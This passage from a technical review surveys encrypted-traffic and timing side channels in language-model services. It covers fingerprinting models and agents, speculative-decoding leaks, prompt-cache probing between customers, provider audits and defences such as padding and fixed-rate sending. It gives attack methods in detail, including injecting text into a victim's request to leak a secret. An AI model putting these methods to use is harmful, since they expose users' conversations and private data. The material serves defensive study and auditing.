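Identifying the model helps an observer, who can then choose a classifier trained for it. But the result may not carry over to a commercial service, because the researchers ran ten freely downloadable models on their own server, and the classifier only had to choose among those ten. The strongest clue came from bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction and were enough on their own for 94.2% accuracy. The size of the smallest burst in a reply hardly varied within a model, but it took eight different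 values across the ten models.

Such a constant is unlikely to come from what the models wrote. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that it reflects the streaming format, the end-of-reply message or metadata. One possible cause is the model's name, which many servers repeat in every message, so a longer name makes every packet longer. If so, a provider could easily remove much of the signal, and a provider that serves all its models in the same format might never have produced it.

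The result for prompt categories is more convincing because Pouryousef and colleagues controlled for prompt length. Some categories have much longer prompts than others (a summarisation request includes the text to summarise), and the encrypted requests alone gave 51.7% accuracy. They therefore excluded the requests and got the 67.4% from the replies alone. They also tested the classifier only on prompts it had not been trained on. However, each category had just ten prompts, so the result is stronger evidence about these sixty prompts than about coding or mathematics questions in general. The classifier often confused coding with mathematics, whose replies arrived at a similar pace.

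The fingerprints were also fairly easy to disrupt. When the researchers wrapped each prompt in extra instructions that left its meaning unchanged, accuracy at identifying the model fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. Doubling the number of candidate models to twenty had less effect, with accuracy still at 92.2%.

### Agents and what they reveal about their users

Agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they do more than write. A web search causes a pause and then a burst of text, while an image arrives as one large transfer. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted the packets and bytes in short slices of time and trained a neural network on these counts. The network identified which of five kinds of behaviour an agent was engaged in with 94.1% accuracy. It also distinguished 50 specialised agents with an F1 score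 of 0.866 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). When the test included agents that were not in the training data, the median score stayed above 0.80.

The choice of agent can itself be sensitive. An observer who sees that someone regularly uses a diagnostic agent may suspect that the person is a doctor or is ill, without reading the conversation. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agents people use reveal their occupation, which they grouped into 12 categories. The correct category was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time for simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, and 58.9% of the time across all jobs. For 49 real people, guesses based on the agents they preferred to use succeeded 69.1% of the time. Picking three categories at random would succeed a quarter of the time.

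These numbers support the modest conclusion that a record of which agents someone uses narrows down their occupation. However, allowing three guesses out of twelve is a lenient test, and 49 people is a small sample. The researchers also wrote prompts specifically to make each agent use its main tools, because they found that casual requests, which ordinary users often make, produced generic traffic that did little to identify the agent.

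Pouryousef and colleagues found that an observer could often identify a team of agents' task from the traffic between the model and a single agent. With ten possible tasks, this traffic was enough to identify the right one 66.5% of the time when the agents all talked to one another and 78% when a central planner coordinated them. Changing the arrangement reduced accuracy much more than limiting the traffic did. When a classifier was trained on one arrangement and tested on the other, its accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Since developers often reorganise their agents, an observer would have to keep collecting new examples.

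Employers could use the same methods to find AI agents that staff have installed without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considers this use and notes that it requires a place on the network to record traffic and a model trained for each agent and each provider. It also notes that the result is only a probability and doesn't identify the program or person responsible. A hostile observer faces the same requirements and limitations. An internet provider can already record the traffic and can use the same trained models on millions of customers. A stranger on café Wi-Fi has to train the models to observe only a handful of people, unless someone else has published them.

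### Encrypted speech

Researchers extracted information from encrypted calls long before AI voice assistants used the same technology. A codec compresses speech for transmission, and a variable bit-rate codec uses more data for complex sounds than for simple ones. Packet lengths therefore vary with the sounds being spoken, even after encryption. Researchers used this pattern to identify the language of internet calls and detect chosen phrases in them. By 2011, a team had produced approximate transcripts by dividing the packet stream into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Later attempts on video-conferencing traffic had significant limits, so a method that works on one system may not work on another.

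The Internet Engineering Task Force responded in 2012 with RFC 6562, which advises against using variable bit-rate codecs in encrypted calls for recorded messages, highly structured dialogue or particularly sensitive conversations. A constant bit rate removes the link between sound and packet size, but it uses more data or makes the audio slightly worse.

No published study appears to have tested the voice modes of AI assistants in this way, but there are reasons to think the old results apply at least in part. The user's half of the conversation is ordinary human speech and crosses the network much as it would in a call. The assistant's half may be easier to recognise than a person's speech, because every customer hears the same few synthetic voices and an observer can record as many samples as needed. An automated booking or banking line that repeats set phrases is close to the structured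 dialogue that the guidelines warn about.

The connection also affects what an observer can learn. WebRTC normally carries compressed speech in small packets at a steady pace, and the codec may or may not vary their size. Over a WebSocket, a server can send uncompressed audio in large chunks. Uncompressed audio uses the same amount of data per second whatever the voice is saying, so the sizes reveal the reply's length but not its sounds. In both cases, an observer can probably tell from the flow of data when the assistant replied and for how long. Until someone publishes measurements, a team that runs a voice service has to take its own, starting by checking whether packet sizes change with the speech during a test call.

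## What server optimisations reveal through response time

An observer can train a classifier on packet sizes and the gaps between packets without knowing what causes them. Many of the gaps come from optimisations that save the server time. The cause matters to a defender because it determines who can exploit the leak and which fix would remove it. Speculative decoding and reply length mostly help someone watching the network, whereas prompt caching mostly helps another user of the same server.

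### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding saves time by having a small model draft tokens for a large one, which can check several in about the time it takes to write one. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects and replaces that token with its own, and the small model resumes drafting from there. A successful round therefore produces a burst of tokens, while a round that fails at the first token produces only one.

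Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, compared how fast successive releases of GPT-4 handled easy requests, such as counting, and hard ones, such as writing a program. The June 2023 release was equally fast on both. The January 2024 preview was 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on easy requests as on hard ones. Carlini and Nasr inferred that OpenAI had adopted an optimisation that speeds up easy requests, though they couldn't tell which one.

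Using network traffic from ChatGPT's website, which an observer could intercept, a classifier picked the language of a GPT-4 reply out of ten candidates 49% of the time. An attempt to tell apart two known requests to Claude 3 Opus was at first only 60% accurate, barely better than chance, because the server sometimes put several tokens into one packet. Accuracy reached 100% after packet sizes were used to count the tokens and the timings were corrected. These results describe past systems, and some soon stopped holding. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5's timings fell to chance within about a month, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

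Carlini and Nasr also considered an attacker who can add text to a victim's request but can't read the reply. Suppose the request contains a secret number, and the attacker adds a yes-or-no question about its first digit. If the small model always drafts "no" and the large model answers correctly, the large model rejects the draft whenever the answer is "yes", which delays the next token. The first wording of the question separated the two cases 56.2% of the time, and the best automatic rewording did so 97.2% of the time. Carlini and Nasr appear to have scored the questions by running both models on 1,000 random numbers, so delays on a real network would lower that figure.

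In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) identified questions from the number of tokens in each decoding round, which an observer can estimate from packet sizes. They sent 50 known medical questions through four speculative decoding schemes. At a low temperature, their classifier identified the right question between 77.6% and 100% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Much of this accuracy depends on knowing the exact wording in advance. The best score on reworded questions, which they tested with three of the schemes, was 40%.

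Timing was the weaker signal here. On a rented server more than 1,500 miles from the client, packet sizes gave 77.6% accuracy, while gaps between packets gave 14.4%. Accuracy from the gaps fell to 6.4% when the researchers simulated a busy server. Most of this leak would therefore remain if an operator evened out the gaps but left the sizes unchanged.

Wei and colleagues' other attack needs only an ordinary account. Some schemes, such as REST, draft from a stored collection of text instead of a small model. REST looks up the latest words in its collection and proposes whatever followed them there, so tokens that arrive together after a successful draft must be in the collection. By asking for text likely to match, Wei and colleagues recovered more than 25 tokens per second, and about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours. They used ShareGPT, a set of 120,000 chat conversations, as a stand-in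 for confidential data.

That count probably overstates the danger. The large model accepts a drafted token only if it would have written the token anyway, so the attacker can confirm that a phrase is in the collection only if the model would have produced it. Stock phrases leak easily, but a customer's account number would show up only if the attacker or the model already had it. This is closer to confirming guesses than to copying a database, although confirming that the collection contains a sentence from a particular medical note could still do harm. Wei and colleagues recommend drafting only from public or anonymised data, which removes the problem. The available defences against the network observer are the general ones of padding, grouping and pacing the output.

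### Total time and the length of the reply

A model without such shortcuts takes roughly the same time over each token, so the total time reveals how many tokens it wrote:

$$T \approx T_{\text{first}} + n\,t$$

Here *T* is the total response time, *T*<sub>first</sub> the time to first token, *n* the number of tokens and *t* the time per token. An observer can estimate *T*<sub>first</sub> and *t* by using the service as a customer, then solve for *n*. This works even if the service doesn't stream its responses.

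In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) used response size and time to infer the target language of translations. Models split some languages into more tokens than others. In one of the three models they tested, Korean takes about twice as many tokens as other languages, so a reply that is short in bytes but slow to arrive is a good candidate for Korean. The observer knew the source language and saw the encrypted lengths and total times of 50 requests by one user. Choosing among nine to twelve languages, the method was right 83.2%, 75.8% and 81.3% of the time for the three models. It always recognised Chinese and Russian but often confused Romance languages with one another.

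Fifty requests in the same pair of languages is a demanding requirement. With a single request, the best model's accuracy was 48%, even with exact token counts. The researchers also ran their own server and processed one request at a time, which keeps *t* steadier than it would be on a commercial service.

Their second target was software that sorts texts into two classes and explains each decision. If explanations for one class tend to be longer, the response time reveals the class. Over the internet, against GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers, Zhang and colleagues identified the class correctly about 75% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. They had to send their own requests every minute to track the server's speed, because GPT-4o's time per token could more than double. They had also written the example answers in the prompt to exaggerate the difference in length. With balanced examples,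 tests on the open model Gemma2-9B identified the class only 63% to 67% of the time, even with exact token counts.

These numbers are also from 2024, but the mechanism doesn't depend on an optimisation that an operator could switch off. A developer can try to make the answers equally long. When the researchers asked for a 60-word explanation, the attack's success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.9% against GPT-4o but rose slightly, from 79.3% to 80.3%, against Gemma2-9B. Developers therefore need to test the instruction on the model they use. Leaving out the explanation is simpler if nobody reads it.

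### Prompt caching between customers

While processing a prompt, the model computes numbers called keys and values for each token. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the server can store them and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same tokens, up to the first difference. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, stores them in blocks of 16 tokens by default and labels each block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash.

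In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured how much time the cache saves on a model with 7 billion parameters. For a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the time to first token was 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the gap grows with the length of the opening and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster processors. It nearly disappears on a busy server, where queueing accounts for most of the delay, so a team that tests only at peak hours could easily miss a leak that is obvious when traffic is low.

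If customers share the cache, a co-tenant who gets a fast reply can suspect that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Addagada distinguishes using this signal to reconstruct unknown text from using it to confirm a guess. Reconstructing free text from 16-token blocks would take around 10<sup>83</sup> guesses, because the attacker must get a whole block right before seeing any effect, whereas confirming a single guess takes one request. Many business prompts are templates with one private field, such as an account number, so an attacker who knows the template can test whether the server has recently handled a particular account, even if the cache uses larger blocks.

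The published attacks pursue different goals, so their success rates aren't comparable. Addagada reports that PromptPeek (2025) identified which prompt from a known list a victim had sent, with 99% to 100% success. InputSnatch (2024) correctly filled in 62% of disease names in medical templates, but only 13.5% of symptom descriptions. EarlyBird (2024) reconstructed prompts token by token with 100% success, but under the least realistic conditions. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, point out that the test ran locally with no network delay, cleared the cache between measurements and needed over 200 measurements per token on average. The attack also relied on one-token blocks, which vLLM has since dropped.

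### What audits of commercial services found

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024, using one account as the victim and another as the attacker. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker then sent one that shared the first 95% of it. They timed 250 responses to these attacker prompts and 250 to prompts that nobody had sent before. They reported caching only if a difference as large as the one between the two sets would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. On the chat services, a test cost between $1.69 and $8.44 at most.

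Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache between unrelated customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. For OpenAI and Azure, the affected service was an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation said. After they reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI had fixed its embedding model before the findings came out.

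Finding no caching was weaker evidence. DeepSeek had a cache and reported its use in every response, yet the timings showed no significant difference.

Most of the direct leaks seem to have closed since then, but an intermediary can reopen them. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) ran similar tests on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that contacted the providers directly. Fahey then sent the requests through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its users' requests to many providers under its own credentials. The provider treats all those users as one organisation, so they share one cache. On Fireworks, the average time to first token was 428 milliseconds for new prompts and 386 milliseconds for prompts that another OpenRouter user had already sent. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider keys.

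The evidence for Groq and OpenAI came from token counts rather than timing. Their responses include a count of the tokens taken from the cache, and through OpenRouter that count revealed other users' prompts directly. It did so on Groq in every test that reported a count, and on OpenAI in 4.8%. The OpenAI figure is far below the 50% detection threshold Fahey had set, but random prompts of this length don't match by accident, so even a few hits mean some sharing took place. Fahey first contacted OpenRouter in November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report, but Fahey describes no fix. Any company that serves many users through a single provider account has the same exposure if those users can choose their own prompts and see the timing or the count.

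### How many measurements an attacker needs

Suppose an attacker already knows the average delay for cached and uncached prompts. The averages differ by *d*, and single measurements scatter around them with standard deviation *s*. Averaging *n* independent measurements reduces the scatter to *s*/√*n*. A cut-off halfway between the two averages lies *d*/2 from each, and keeping errors to about 2% in each direction means making that distance two standard deviations of the average:

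$$\frac{d}{2} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

The table assumes that *s* is 50 milliseconds, an illustrative value for a connection over the internet.

| Gap between cached and uncached | Measurements for about 2% error | Error rate with one measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 ms (one 16-token block, scaled from Addagada) | about 51,000 | nearly 50% |
| 10 ms | 400 | 46% |
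| 42 ms (Fireworks through OpenRouter) | 23 | 34% |
| 100 ms | 4 | 16% |
| 117 ms (2,119 tokens, from Addagada) | 3 | 12% |

The first row helps explain why Gu and colleagues failed to extract prompts piece by piece. They couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token, and a single wrong token ruins every later guess.

Cache probes also break the assumption behind the middle column. The attacker has to send a prompt to find out whether it is in the cache, which also puts it there. A second probe will be fast whether or not the victim ever sent the prompt, so only the first is informative and the right-hand column applies. The attacker gets another useful measurement only after the entry has left the cache and the victim has sent the prompt again. A one-off question is therefore much safer than an application's system prompt, which the application may send thousands of times a day.

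An auditor who controls both accounts doesn't have this problem, since the "victim" can send a fresh random prompt for every measurement. This makes audits good at detecting shared caches, but their tiny p-values are a poor measure of how often an attacker would be right about one prompt. Gu and colleagues' average precision is a better measure. It was mostly around 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

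Measurements taken close together also tend to be similar because the server's load changes slowly, so 400 timings from one busy minute provide much less information than 400 independent ones. Testers can reduce this problem by alternating cached and uncached requests, as Fahey did, instead of measuring all of one kind first.

### Repairs for shared caches

Giving each customer a separate cache removes the timing signal, because one customer's requests never match another's. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation, Anthropic by workspace, Azure by subscription, Amazon Bedrock by account and Google's Vertex AI by project.

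CVE-2025-46570, an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, covers the timing leak from vLLM's shared cache. Pennas and colleagues report that the project then added `cache_salt`, an optional value sent with a request. vLLM still shares the cache by default, so operators who run it themselves still have the leak after upgrading unless they set a salt.

A salt is a value that the server mixes into the hash of a prompt's first block. Since each block's hash depends on the one before, a different salt changes every hash, and identical prompts from two customers no longer match. The operator's server has to choose the salt based on the customer's verified identity, because an attacker who could supply the victim's salt could probe the victim's cache. Salts don't help with semantic caches, which return a stored answer to any sufficiently similar question. For those, the operator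 has to limit each search to the customer's own entries.

Researchers disagree about how much isolation slows responses. Gu and colleagues expected little slowdown, because different users rarely send the same long opening. Pennas and colleagues cite earlier work that found up to 30% reuse between users. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, report that isolation raised the median time to first token by roughly 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters at moderate load, and several-fold on smaller models as load rose. Both 2026 papers propose alternatives to isolation, which gave their authors some reason to choose workloads where it performs badly. But the disagreement is mostly about who the customers are. Unrelated companies share little text, whereas requests from users of one application may all begin with the same 2,000-token system prompt.

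For the second situation, Addagada proposes applying the salt only where the private part of the prompt begins. Users can then reuse the cached common opening without being able to match each other's private text. With 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, Addagada calculates, but has not measured, a time to first token of 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps 93% of the benefit of full sharing. However, vLLM's current salt can't start partway through a prompt, and someone has to decide where the private part begins. If the system prompt is itself a trade secret, outsiders must not share that part of the cache either.

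With selective sharing, software determines which cached blocks users can share. In CacheSolidarity, the system that Pennas and colleagues built on vLLM, each cached block has an owner. When a second user's request matches some of another user's blocks and then diverges, the system flags the last block they had in common. Other users can then reuse the text up to the flag, but only a later block's owner can reuse it. An attacker who tries one name after another in a template therefore gets a single useful guess. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with a separate cache for each user.

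That one guess leaves a real gap. In their simulations on four sets of real prompts, an attacker using a language model to fill in blanks recovered the secret on the first guess in 1.5% to 5% of cases. Someone who only wants to know whether a bank's assistant has discussed a particular account needs only one guess, and the system would let it through unless another user had already triggered the flag.

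Yan and Zhang keep the cache shared but delay some cached replies so that they take as long as uncached ones. Their software counts how many different continuations users have tried after each sensitive opening, and starts the delays once the count passes a limit. It delays the whole stream by the same amount, because if it held back only the first token, the tokens waiting behind it would arrive in a burst and reveal that the reply was cached. The processor still skips the repeated work, and Yan and Zhang report up to 1.6 times the throughput of isolation, with three known attacks reduced to nearly the level of guessing. They don't claim to protect against probes that arrive before the limit, so a single well-chosen guess can succeed here too. Where one correct guess would be harmful, the private part of the prompt needs a cache that no other customer can reach.

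## Hiding size and timing, and what it costs

Separate caches stop one customer from timing another's prompts, but they don't protect users from a network observer. To do that, an operator has to change the traffic itself. The table lists the main ways to change it, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Defence | What it hides | What an observer still sees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | The exact length of each chunk | The number of chunks, the gaps between them, the approximate total length | Some extra bytes |
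| Token batching | The length and timing of single tokens | The size and timing of each group | A short delay |
| Injected packets | Which packets are real | A blurred version of the original pattern | Two to three times the traffic |
| Fixed-size chunks at a fixed rate | All sizes and gaps within the reply | When the reply starts and ends | Filler bytes and a short delay |
| Shaping with differential privacy | Everything beyond a limit the operator sets | A bounded amount about size and timing | More filler and delay as the limit gets stricter |
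| No streaming | All sizes and gaps within the reply | Total size and total time | The user waits for the whole reply |

None of these defenses replaces separate caches, because a co-tenant receives the reply to their own probe and can tell which bytes are real and when the first real byte arrived.

### Random padding and the providers that adopted it

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* (14 March 2024) describes an early fix. Cloudflare runs models for customers and offers a gateway that forwards requests to other providers. After hearing from Weiss and colleagues, it added a field called `p`, containing a string of random length, to the streamed chunks of both services. In Cloudflare's sample reply, these strings are 2 to 37 characters long, and the tokens are 2 to 9 characters long. Customers did not have to change their software.

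McDonald and Bar Or showed that traffic patterns could reveal a conversation's topic, and they began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several had not replied by November. According to Microsoft, OpenAI added a field named `obfuscation` that holds random text of variable length. Azure copied the idea, and Mistral added a field with a similar effect.

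OpenAI includes the extra field by default in its Chat Completions interface. Developers can set `include_obfuscation` to false to save bandwidth if they trust the network links between their application and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* describes the same option for the Responses interface. A reviewer can search an application's code for this setting and, if it is false, should ask how the developers established that the links were trustworthy.

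Random padding hides individual tokens better than it hides the whole reply. Suppose each of 400 chunks carries one token and between 0 and 39 random characters, with every length equally likely. The padding has a standard deviation of 11.5 characters, which is more than the length of most tokens, so one chunk reveals little. Over the whole reply, however, the random lengths partly cancel out. An observer who knows the average padding can estimate the average token length with a standard error of

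$$\frac{11.5}{\sqrt{400}} \approx 0.6 \text{ characters}$$

The observer can also count the chunks exactly, and padding doesn't change the gaps between them.

### Whether padding is enough

To test the deployed fix, McDonald and Bar Or recorded new traffic from GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers, with the padding on and off. Padding lowered LightGBM's AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%. They suggest the remaining leak comes from timing and from sizes that add up over the reply, as in the example above.

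The fall is more informative than either score. In McDonald and Bar Or's first collection, the same classifier scored 91.3% on unpadded traffic from this model, which is lower than its score on padded traffic in the second collection. They don't explain the difference.

They nevertheless judge that padding makes the attack probably no longer a practical risk, at least with current techniques. Both work for Microsoft, which had just deployed it. They do not project how many false alarms an observer would face with padded traffic, but an indirect comparison gives their view some support. Without padding, the best classifier for this model scored 93.4% in the first collection, and its projected precision was only 1.5% at 20% recall, with 10,000 background conversations for each target.

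At 100 to 1, the same false-alarm rate gives a precision of about 60%. This is only a rough guide to padded traffic, because classifiers with similar AUPRC scores can have very different false-alarm rates. Still, it suggests padding may defeat mass surveillance without protecting someone a government already suspects. There doesn't seem to be an independent retest of the padded services from 2026, so the best evidence on them is still Microsoft's own.

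### Why timing survives padding

Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage*, use a standard rule from information theory to divide a leak into parts:

$$I(X;Y) = I(X;\text{size}) + I(X;\text{direction}\mid\text{size}) + I(X;\text{timing}\mid\text{size, direction})$$

Here *X* is the secret, such as the topic, *Y* is everything the observer measures, and *I* is the amount of information in bits. The last term is what timing adds for an observer who already knows the sizes and directions. Padding reduces the first term but can increase the last. If size and timing both indicate the same topic, the formula counts that information under size, but the observer can still get it from timing once padding has hidden the sizes.

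Liu and colleagues ran their own test on visits to 95 websites over Tor, an anonymity network that sends data in 512-byte cells. Cell sizes revealed almost nothing, but the pattern of cell directions still leaked an estimated 0.637 bits. They also cite a 2023 review of nine defences against website identification, which found that most did not give the protection their designers claimed.

For chat, how much leakage remains depends on how the server generates text. *NetEcho* (October 2025) trained classifiers to choose among ten medical or ten legal topics, once using token lengths and once using only the number of tokens that arrived together. Guessing would score 10%.

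| Chat service | Medical, with token lengths | Medical, grouping alone | Legal, with token lengths | Legal, grouping alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's website | 98.2% | 73.3% | 92.9% | 54.5% |
| A website built on GPT | 92.0% | 11.2% | 89.2% | 10.5% |
| An open model with speculative decoding | 91.6% | 77.7% | 89.6% | 64.9% |

The researchers conclude from a simulation that padding would reduce accuracy to the level of grouping alone, which is close to guessing for the website built on GPT. DeepSeek's model and the open model often produce several tokens in one step, and the resulting bursts remain visible after padding, so operators of such models also need to disguise timing. The GPT result does not prove safety either, because token counts do not include the exact gaps between packets, which McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers also used.

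Agents have the same problem. Pouryousef and colleagues removed every feature based on packet or byte size from their recordings of agents working in teams. The classifier still identified the team's task 54.0% of the time when the agents all talked to one another and 58.7% when a planner coordinated them. With every feature, it was right about 86% of the time, and guessing would be right 10% of the time. They did not test any provider's padding, but padding only the size of agents' messages would probably leave much of the workflow visible.

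### Grouping tokens

Batching means holding tokens until several are ready and sending them as one chunk. McDonald and Bar Or simulated it by adding together the sizes and gaps in traffic they had recorded. With groups of five tokens, the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. They chose that model for their summary because it was highly vulnerable and the defences helped it unusually little. For most of the other models, groups of five removed most of the risk. They don't know why GPT-4o mini was different.

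Results from services that already batch tokens are less reassuring. The attack still scored 99.1% against Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus, which sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and 91.2% against Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six. An operator should therefore test the attack on recordings of its real batched traffic instead of relying on a simulation.

Sending tokens in even small groups seems to make it harder for an observer to recover the exact words. *NetEcho* tested its attack on GPT through a website that sent one token at a time and through OpenAI's API, which usually sent two. It scored each reconstructed reply by its character-level similarity to the original, where 1 is an exact match. The average score fell from 0.845 on the website to 0.474 on the API for medical replies, and from 0.857 to 0.493 for legal ones.

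Batching costs time because early tokens wait for later ones. If tokens arrive *t* milliseconds apart and the server sends them in groups of *N*, the average wait is

$$\frac{(N-1)\,t}{2}$$

The ten models that Pouryousef and colleagues ran had median gaps of about 19 to 52 milliseconds between packets. If each packet held one token, sending tokens in groups of five would delay the average token by 38 to 104 milliseconds and the first token in each group by 76 to 208. Batching doesn't add traffic and usually reduces it, because fewer chunks need headers.

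### Adding false packets

With packet injection, the server sends fake packets of realistic sizes at random times, and the user's software discards them. McDonald and Bar Or prefer this method to a fixed sending rate because it doesn't delay real tokens. They estimate that it typically doubles or triples traffic.

In their simulation, injection reduced the score for GPT-4o mini from 98.1% to 93.3%. It worked much better on some other models against classifiers that used only size, reducing the score from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 Mini and from 87.8% to 70.8% for DeepSeek R1 on Microsoft's servers. It had less effect on classifiers that used only timing. No model's score there fell by more than eight points, and the scores for Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash hardly changed.

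A second simulation, in *NetEcho*, inserted copies of real packets at random positions. Increasing the number of packets by up to 20% made little difference in most tests, which suggests that a few false packets are not worth adding. Doubling the number reduced accuracy at choosing among ten topics to between 12% and 39%. An observer who trained a classifier on traffic with similar false packets might do better.

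### Recovering conversations despite defences

*NetEcho* describes seven common ways to deploy a chat service and reports an average success rate of 95% in recovering both prompts and replies. If the services attacked had effective padding, this result would contradict McDonald and Bar Or's view that padding removes the practical risk.

But the researchers attacked only six of the seven arrangements. They left out the vendors' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which they describe as both batching and padding their traffic. One of the six had no defence, and the other five either relied on batching or had defences that did not cover the observed link. In all six, the observer could still work out the length of each token or small group of tokens.

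The last kind of failure, which is easy to miss, happens when a company's server removes the provider's padding before passing a reply to the user. Suppose a company builds a medical chatbot on a provider's padded API. The padding protects the reply only as far as the company's server, which removes it and sends unpadded tokens to the patient. An observer on the patient's Wi-Fi can then read the token lengths. The researchers found that popular web frameworks had no support for padding, so the company would have to add it. Anyone checking such a service needs to record packets at the user's end.

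The 95% figure also depends on a lenient definition of success. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the similarity scores for the prompt and the reply averaged at least 50%. The attack first searches the attacker's own collection for conversations with similar traffic. On the medical data, the conversations it found already had an average similarity in meaning of 0.86 for replies and 0.94 for prompts, before any reconstruction. All the medical prompts followed a standard format, so prompts for patients with different illnesses would still be similar. After the full attack, the similarity for prompts was between 0.94 and 0.96.

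The legal replies are better evidence that the attack recovers text. Their character-level similarity rose from 0.42 for the conversations found by the search to between 0.86 and 0.94 on the three services that exposed the length of every token, so those reconstructions must have been close to the original wording.

The attacker must also know which model the service uses, have access to the same application and record thousands of their own conversations on similar subjects. In the tests, the victims' conversations came from the same datasets as the attacker's recordings. These requirements suit a curious colleague who uses the same specialised tool better than a stranger trying to read general conversations. The attack isn't expensive, however. The main tests cost about $55 in fees, plus time on the researchers' own processors, and extending the legal test from 10 topics to 100 cost about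 $1,000.

The results show that batching alone is a weak defence for a specialised service, and that a provider's padding may not reach the people it is meant to protect. They are not evidence that padding fails when a service applies it on the link to the user.

### Fixed chunks at a fixed rate

A server can hide both size and timing by sending chunks of the same size on a regular schedule. If no text is ready, it sends a chunk of filler. For chunks of *s* bytes sent every Δ seconds,

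$$\text{bandwidth} = \frac{s}{\Delta} \qquad\qquad \text{average delay} \approx \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

Sending a 256-byte chunk every 50 milliseconds uses 5,120 bytes per second. A token that becomes ready at a random moment waits 25 milliseconds on average and at most 50, provided no queue builds up. Halving the interval would halve the delay and double the bandwidth.

Fixed-rate sending suits chat text, which is small and fairly steady, better than web pages, which load in large bursts. Its reputation for using a lot of bandwidth comes mostly from research on websites, where Liu and colleagues put the extra bandwidth of BuFLO, an early defence of this kind, at over 100%. *NetEcho* reports about 102 bytes of fixed data around each token on DeepSeek's website. With an average token of 4.5 characters, an ordinary stream of 48 tokens per second would also use 5.1 kB per second. If the fixed chunks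 had the same overhead, each would have room for 154 characters of text, or about 3,000 characters per second, so queues would be unlikely. Keeping to the schedule is harder, and chunks that leave late whenever the server is busy bring back some of the timing leak.

An observer can still work out how long a reply took by counting its chunks. A 12-second reply, for example, uses 240. The server can hide the exact duration by sending filler until the next of several preset durations, such as 10, 20, 40 or 80 seconds. The 12-second reply then lasts 20 seconds on the network and uses 102 kB instead of 61, but the user still has all the text after 12 seconds. The observer learns only which of the four durations applied, at most two bits of information.

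If the stream begins only when the first token is ready, it also reveals the time to first token, so the server should start sending filler as soon as the request arrives. The user's software should also pad the request, because its length can reveal what kind of task it contains.

### Shaping with a measured limit

Differential privacy offers a way to save some bandwidth by accepting a small leak of known size. It is a mathematical limit on how much any observation can depend on the secret. Let *M* be the software that shapes the traffic, *x* and *x*′ two similar streams, and *S* any set of patterns an observer might see. The software meets the standard if

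$$P[M(x)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(x')\in S] + \delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. McDonald and Bar Or describe one system of this kind, NetShaper, which sits between the server and the network and adjusts sizes and timing at regular intervals. Such a system can choose how much to send in each interval by adding random noise to the amount of data waiting. If the result is more than the waiting data, the system adds filler, and if it is less, the system holds the rest for later.

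Suppose ε is 1, δ is zero, and an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a conversation is about a particular topic rather than a similar alternative. Seeing the traffic can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%. This limit holds for any classifier and any amount of training data, so it is a stronger assurance than a test against three classifiers.

The assurance covers only streams that differ by no more than an amount chosen in advance, and a one-line answer may differ from a long essay by more than that. It also weakens with each further conversation on the same topic. Under the simplest rule, the values of ε add up, so ten conversations with ε = 1 each give a total of 10, and the observer's estimate could rise from 1% to over 99%. More careful accounting gives a better limit, but someone who asks about the same illness every day still needs much stricter settings than someone who asks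 once. Stricter settings mean more filler and longer delays, and nobody seems to have published measurements of either for a commercial chat service.

### Sending the whole reply at once

Microsoft advises users worried about this kind of surveillance to choose services that don't stream. It also suggests using a VPN. A VPN keeps a local observer from seeing which service the user is contacting, but it doesn't necessarily disguise the size and timing of the packets inside its encrypted connection.

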